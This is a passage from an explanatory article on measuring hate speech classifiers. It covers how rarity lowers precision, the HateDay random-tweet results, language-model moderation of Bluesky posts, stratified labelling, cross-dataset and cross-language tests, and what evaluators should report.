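The classifier sorts posts equally well in every row. To reach 90% precision at a prevalence of 0.7% with the same recall, it would have to flag no more than about one in 1,600 harmless posts.

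### Separating rarity from harder posts

Recall and the false positive rate, unlike precision, do not depend on how common hate speech is, so a team can compare them on the old test set and the random sample, using the same cut-off. If both stay the same, precision fell only because hate speech is rarer in the random sample.

Reweighting the old test set can also estimate precision, F1 or average precision at a new prevalence. Each hateful post gets a weight of π_new ÷ π_old and each harmless post a weight of (1 − π_new) ÷ (1 − π_old), where π is the share of posts that are hateful. Suppose the old test set has 700 hateful posts and 1,300 harmless ones, and the classifier flags 560 of the hateful posts and 65 of the harmless ones. To match a prevalence of 0.7%, each hateful post gets a weight of 0.02 and each harmless post 1.53. Precision falls from 90% to 11.2 ÷ (11.2 + 99.3), or 10%.

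Now suppose that in a random sample of 100,000 posts the classifier finds 420 of the 700 hateful ones and flags 9,930 of the 99,300 harmless ones, which gives a precision of 4%. The rarity of hateful posts explains the fall in precision from 90% to 10%. The further fall to 4% occurs because the classifier does worse on these posts than on those in the dataset, with recall dropping from 80% to 60% and the false positive rate doubling to 10%.

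Reweighting works poorly for a classifier that rarely flags harmless posts. One that flags 0.1% of them would make about one false alarm among 1,300 harmless posts, which is too few for a reliable estimate of its false alarm rate.

### A day of random tweets

For HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues used a collection of nearly all the tweets posted in the 24 hours starting on September 21, 2022, about 375 million. The collection captured tweets ten minutes after posting, so Twitter had little time to remove any. Tonneau and colleagues dropped retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and four countries (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), 240,000 in all.

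Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided. All three agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all tweets are neutral. The prevalence of hateful tweets averaged 0.7% and ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese.

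The researchers tested Perspective, two small language models (Llama 3.1 and Aya 23), and up to five popular public classifiers for each language or country. They compared results on HateDay with results on the HateCheck functional tests and on a sample from existing hate speech datasets in the same language or country.

| Test | Average precision, mean over models | Score of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
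| HateCheck | 87.2% | about 69% (English version) |
| Existing datasets | 40% | varies, probably at most 22% in English |
| HateDay | 9.4% | 0.7% |

The 9.4% figure includes weak models. The best model's scores ranged from 6.5% (Turkish) to 42.9% (India) across samples and averaged about 20%. No model reached 50% in both precision and recall on any sample. The drop resembles the one on Nigerian tweets, where average precision fell from 74% on held-out posts to 21% on random ones.

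### How much of the drop is rarity

The 22% in the table is an inference. A random ranking scores about the share of posts that are hateful, and the weakest English classifier scored 22% on the existing datasets, so probably no more than 22% of those posts were hateful. Only 0.4% of the random English tweets were hateful.

One English classifier, which Vidgen and colleagues trained on texts that annotators wrote to fool it, had an average precision of 55% on the existing datasets and 4.2% on random tweets. The rarity of hateful posts among random tweets could explain this drop on its own. If a classifier's scores for hateful and harmless posts follow two normal curves of equal width, and its average precision is 55% when 22% of posts are hateful, then its average precision would be about 3% when 0.4% are hateful, even though it distinguishes the two kinds of post equally well.

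A Spanish classifier beat Perspective by 73% to 51% on the existing datasets, but on random tweets it scored 8% and Perspective 34%. The rarity of hate speech in random tweets cannot explain this reversal, because rarity lowers both scores and seldom changes their order. The order also reversed in Indonesian, where a local classifier fell from 90% to 3.5% while Perspective fell from 66% to 11%. Both local classifiers were probably trained on posts like those in the existing datasets, or on some of the same posts, which gave them an advantage that disappeared on random tweets.

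### What the classifiers got wrong

On average, 32.3% of the 50 tweets that the best model scored highest in each sample were offensive but not hateful. In five of the twelve samples, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the top of the ranking. Other false positives quoted hate to question it, or were replies that no one could judge without seeing the rest of the conversation.

A hateful tweet counted as missed if its score was outside the top 1%. Attacks over politics were overrepresented among the missed tweets in 10 of the 12 samples, and attacks over gender in 7. Attacks over religion and race, which existing datasets cover better, were mostly underrepresented.

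Tonneau and colleagues then measured how closely the targets that researchers had studied in each language or country matched the targets of hate in its random tweets. The best model's score was higher where the match was closer (r = 0.76). The amount of labelled data was not significantly correlated with the score (r = −0.47, p = 0.13). Both results rest on only twelve points, some of which share models and datasets. The correlation with target match also does not adjust for the prevalence of hate. Higher prevalence raises average precision by itself, and India had both the most hate and the highest score. Still, the finding is consistent with the pattern of missed tweets, and it suggests that a team should next label posts about targets its data lacks.

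HateDay has other limits:

- **Few hateful tweets.** The number per sample ranges from 31 in Kenya to 430 in India. Perspective's 9.1% in Kenya has a margin of error of 6.1 points. (The Indian count does not fit the reported prevalence of 1.7%, which would give 340.)
- **Differing definitions.** HateDay counts attacks on political groups as hate, and many classifiers learned from data that does not. The best Nigerian classifier may owe some of its success to having trained under nearly the same definition.
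- **One platform and one day.** The results may not hold for other platforms or for a week with a different news story.
- **Weak language models.** Llama 3.1 and Aya 23 date from 2024 and had 8 billion parameters each. The prompt gave them no definition of hate. Their score was the share of three runs that answered "hateful", so it could take only four values and left thousands of tweets tied, which handicaps a model in a ranking test.

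### The cost of human review

When a classifier makes this many false alarms, platforms usually have people check the posts it flags. The share of all posts that people must read is

share reviewed = recall × prevalence ÷ precision

At a prevalence of 0.7%, the classifier in the first table flags 0.8 × 0.007 ÷ 0.101, or about 5.5%, of all posts.

The classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested did worse. Reviewers would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. Reading 10% would catch 70% to 90% of hateful tweets in most samples but only 40% in Turkish, and reading 1% would catch 20% to 40% in most samples. On the day the researchers studied, 10% was 19,300 tweets for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. At 30 seconds per decision, reviewing that many would take about 20 eight-hour shifts a day for Kenya and 5,300 for English.

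Platforms can do somewhat better than this, because they also have user reports, account histories and private models. They may also care less about how many hateful posts exist than about how many people see them, which a team without view counts cannot measure.

### Newer models on random posts

Researchers have now tested much stronger models on random posts, though for harmful content in general. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues drew 1,000 posts at random from 1.14 billion on the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled each post, including its images, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 2.7% of these posts unsafe, compared with 83.7% of 1,000 posts that Bluesky's own moderation system had flagged. The models received Bluesky's full policy in the prompt.

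| System | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | F1, random posts | F1, flagged posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.91 |

The F1 of 0.92 means little, because calling every one of those posts unsafe would give 0.91. Gemini 3.5's precision and recall imply that it flagged about two-thirds of the safe posts in that set, which were hard cases that Bluesky's system had already misclassified. In the random sample, it flagged only 1% to 2% of the safe posts, but its F1 was much lower because unsafe posts were so rare.

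These scores are much better than those on HateDay, but the two tests are not comparable. "Unsafe" covers pornography, self-harm, threats and rudeness as well as intolerance, and it is about four times as common as hate is on HateDay. The random sample had only about 25 unsafe posts, so the 95% confidence interval for Gemini 3.5's recall runs from about 47% to 82%.

Adding detailed enforcement rules to the policy in the prompt roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged. Llama Guard, a model specialised for safety, scored an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it is based on.

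### Sampling a test set cheaply

To measure precision, a team only has to label posts that the classifier flags. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports a precision of 0.837 for Bluesky's system, measured this way. Measuring recall costs more because the team must also find the hateful posts that the classifier missed. Estimating recall to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 hateful posts. At a prevalence of 0.7%, the team would have to label about 14,000 random posts to find that many, which would cost about $7,400 at the 52 cents a tweet that Rahman and colleagues paid.

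A team can reduce the cost of labeling by splitting the platform's posts into bands of classifier scores and sampling each band at a known rate. Here is an invented example with a million posts.

| Score band | Posts | Labelled | Hateful among them | Posts each label stands for | Estimated hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 280 | 10 | 2,800 |
| Next 9% | 90,000 | 2,000 | 60 | 45 | 2,700 |
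| Remaining 90% | 900,000 | 5,000 | 8 | 180 | 1,440 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 348 | | 6,940 |

If the classifier flags the top 1%, its recall is 2,800 ÷ 6,940, or 40%. A simple random sample of 8,000 posts would have contained only about 55 hateful ones, instead of 348. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the bottom band, where finding 8 hateful posts among 5,000 labeled ones is compatible with a total of anywhere from about 600 to 2,800. That range puts recall between 34% and 46%, so extra labels should go to the bottom band.

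Labelling mistakes matter more in a random sample than in a filtered one. If 0.7% of posts are hateful and annotators mark one harmless post in 500 as hateful, those mistakes will make up more than a fifth of all the hateful labels. A careful second reading of every post labelled hateful takes little time, because there are few of them.

### Testing on another team's dataset

A team without access to a random sample of posts can run a cross-dataset test, as Wiegand and colleagues did. This takes less work because the posts are already labelled.

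In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) ran such tests with newer models and measured ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ROC AUC does not depend on prevalence, so the rarity of hateful posts cannot lower it, but this also makes it a poor guide to workload. If the scores of hateful and harmless posts were normally distributed with equal variance, the classifier in the first table would have an AUC of 0.96, yet nine in ten of its flags would be wrong at a prevalence of 0.7%.

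They trained each model on one of three datasets and tested it on that dataset and four others. Besides ordinary fine-tuning, they tried a checklist, in which a language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a post, such as whether it uses a slur. A small decision tree then learns from the training dataset how to turn the answers into a label. The table shows AUC on test posts from the training dataset, then the average AUC on the other four datasets.

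| Model | Trained on Measuring Hate Speech | Trained on HateXplain | Trained on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.87 → 0.74 | 0.87 → 0.69 | 0.85 → 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned | 0.91 → 0.89 | 0.92 → 0.86 | 0.95 → 0.86 |
| Mistral 24B, fine-tuned | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.92 → 0.66 | 0.93 → 0.81 |
| Mistral 24B, checklist | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.83 → 0.90 | 0.93 → 0.86 |

When tested on other datasets, BERT lost 13 to 18 points, while the much larger Gemma lost 2 to 9. Larger models did not always transfer well, and Mistral fell to chance level on HateCheck after training on HateXplain. The checklist sometimes did better outside its training dataset, probably because HateCheck and another of the test sets contain clearer cases. A team can run this kind of cross-dataset test in an afternoon, but the size of a drop is hard to interpret because the datasets differ in difficulty.

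### Testing across languages

In the largest recent comparison across languages, *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B separately on data in each of 14 languages and tested each version on all 14. When tested on the language they were trained on, the versions had macro F1 scores from 75 for Korean and Chinese to 96 for English. Scores on other languages were mostly lower. The English version scored 78 on French and 69 on German, and the Bengali version scored 42 on German. A few versions did as well on another language as the version trained on that language. The Urdu version scored 85 on Hindi, the same as the Hindi version.

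Even the scores within a language do not show how well the classifiers would perform on a platform, because 30% to 63% of the test posts were hateful. On a balanced test, a classifier with 94% recall and a 6% false positive rate would score 94, the same as the French version. If 0.7% of posts were hateful, that classifier's precision would be about 10%.

Bokaei and colleagues found that similarity between two languages predicted transfer better (rank correlation 0.46) than overlap in collection dates or similarity in dataset size. But each language had its own dataset, so changing the language also changed the collection method. Classifiers transferred well among English, French, Spanish and German, and the data for all four came from combined collections that one team had compiled.

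Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, tried to separate the effect of changing the dataset from the effect of changing the language. They trained a classifier on one English dataset and tested it on a second dataset with English, French and Arabic parts. The drop in performance on the English part measures the dataset effect, and any further drop on the French or Arabic part measures the language effect. The change of dataset caused a much larger drop. However, about a third of the training posts were offensive, against 88% of the posts in the English part of the second dataset. Macro F1 is sensitive to this difference in prevalence, so the measured dataset effect includes it.

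### When a drop reflects a different definition

Differing definitions also cause part of such drops. In Bokaei and colleagues' comparison, the Urdu dataset's definition includes profanity and insults aimed at individuals, while the Turkish one covers only attacks based on an identifying trait. A classifier that learned the Urdu definition would flag ordinary insults in Turkish, which would be errors under the Turkish labels.

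Researchers can give the same posts opposite labels. The HateXplain dataset labels hateful and offensive posts separately. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) counts both as hate, which makes 59% of the posts hateful. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) counts only posts that a majority of annotators called hate speech. But for the Davidson tweets, it also counts offensive tweets that at least one annotator called hate speech, and these make up 69.8% of its hateful examples. Scores that two papers report on "HateXplain" or "Davidson" may therefore be for different tasks.

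To check for this, a team can have people relabel a few hundred of the other dataset's posts under its own definition. If the new labels score an F1 of 75 against the original ones, a classifier that scores 60 is only 15 points below people applying the team's definition. The team can also score the classifier against the new labels.

Disputed labels need the same care. Girón and colleagues describe a post that contains a form of the n-word and calls people dirty, and they treat the dataset's "not hateful" label as a mistake. But that form of the word is often used without hostility, so the annotators may have been right.

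### What to report

Anyone who publishes a score for a hate speech classifier should report:

- **The sampling method.** This includes the platform, the dates, the delay between posting and collection, and the team's record of its filters.
- **The definition.** Readers need the labelling instructions, the number of annotators per post and any merging of labels.
- **The prevalence.** The number of hateful test posts should accompany their share, because confidence intervals depend on it.
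- **The cut-off.** The team should choose it on separate posts, since choosing it on the test posts inflates the score.
- **Confidence intervals.** A simple method is the bootstrap, which draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score a thousand times or so. If some authors wrote many of the posts, the draw should be by author.
- **Results with and without query words.** The team should give recall and the false positive rate for each group.

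The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a random sample of 20,000 posts. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Posts | Hateful posts | Hateful posts found | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 328 with a query word | 28 | 25, or 89% (73–96%) | 90 of 300, or 30% |
| 19,672 without one | 112 | 59, or 53% (43–62%) | 109 of 19,560, or 0.6% |
| All 20,000 | 140 | 84, or 60% (52–68%) | 199 of 19,860, or 1.0% |

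Prevalence is 0.7% (0.59–0.83%), and precision is 84 out of 283, or 30% (25–35%). If the team had collected the test set with its query words, measured recall would have been 89% instead of 60%.
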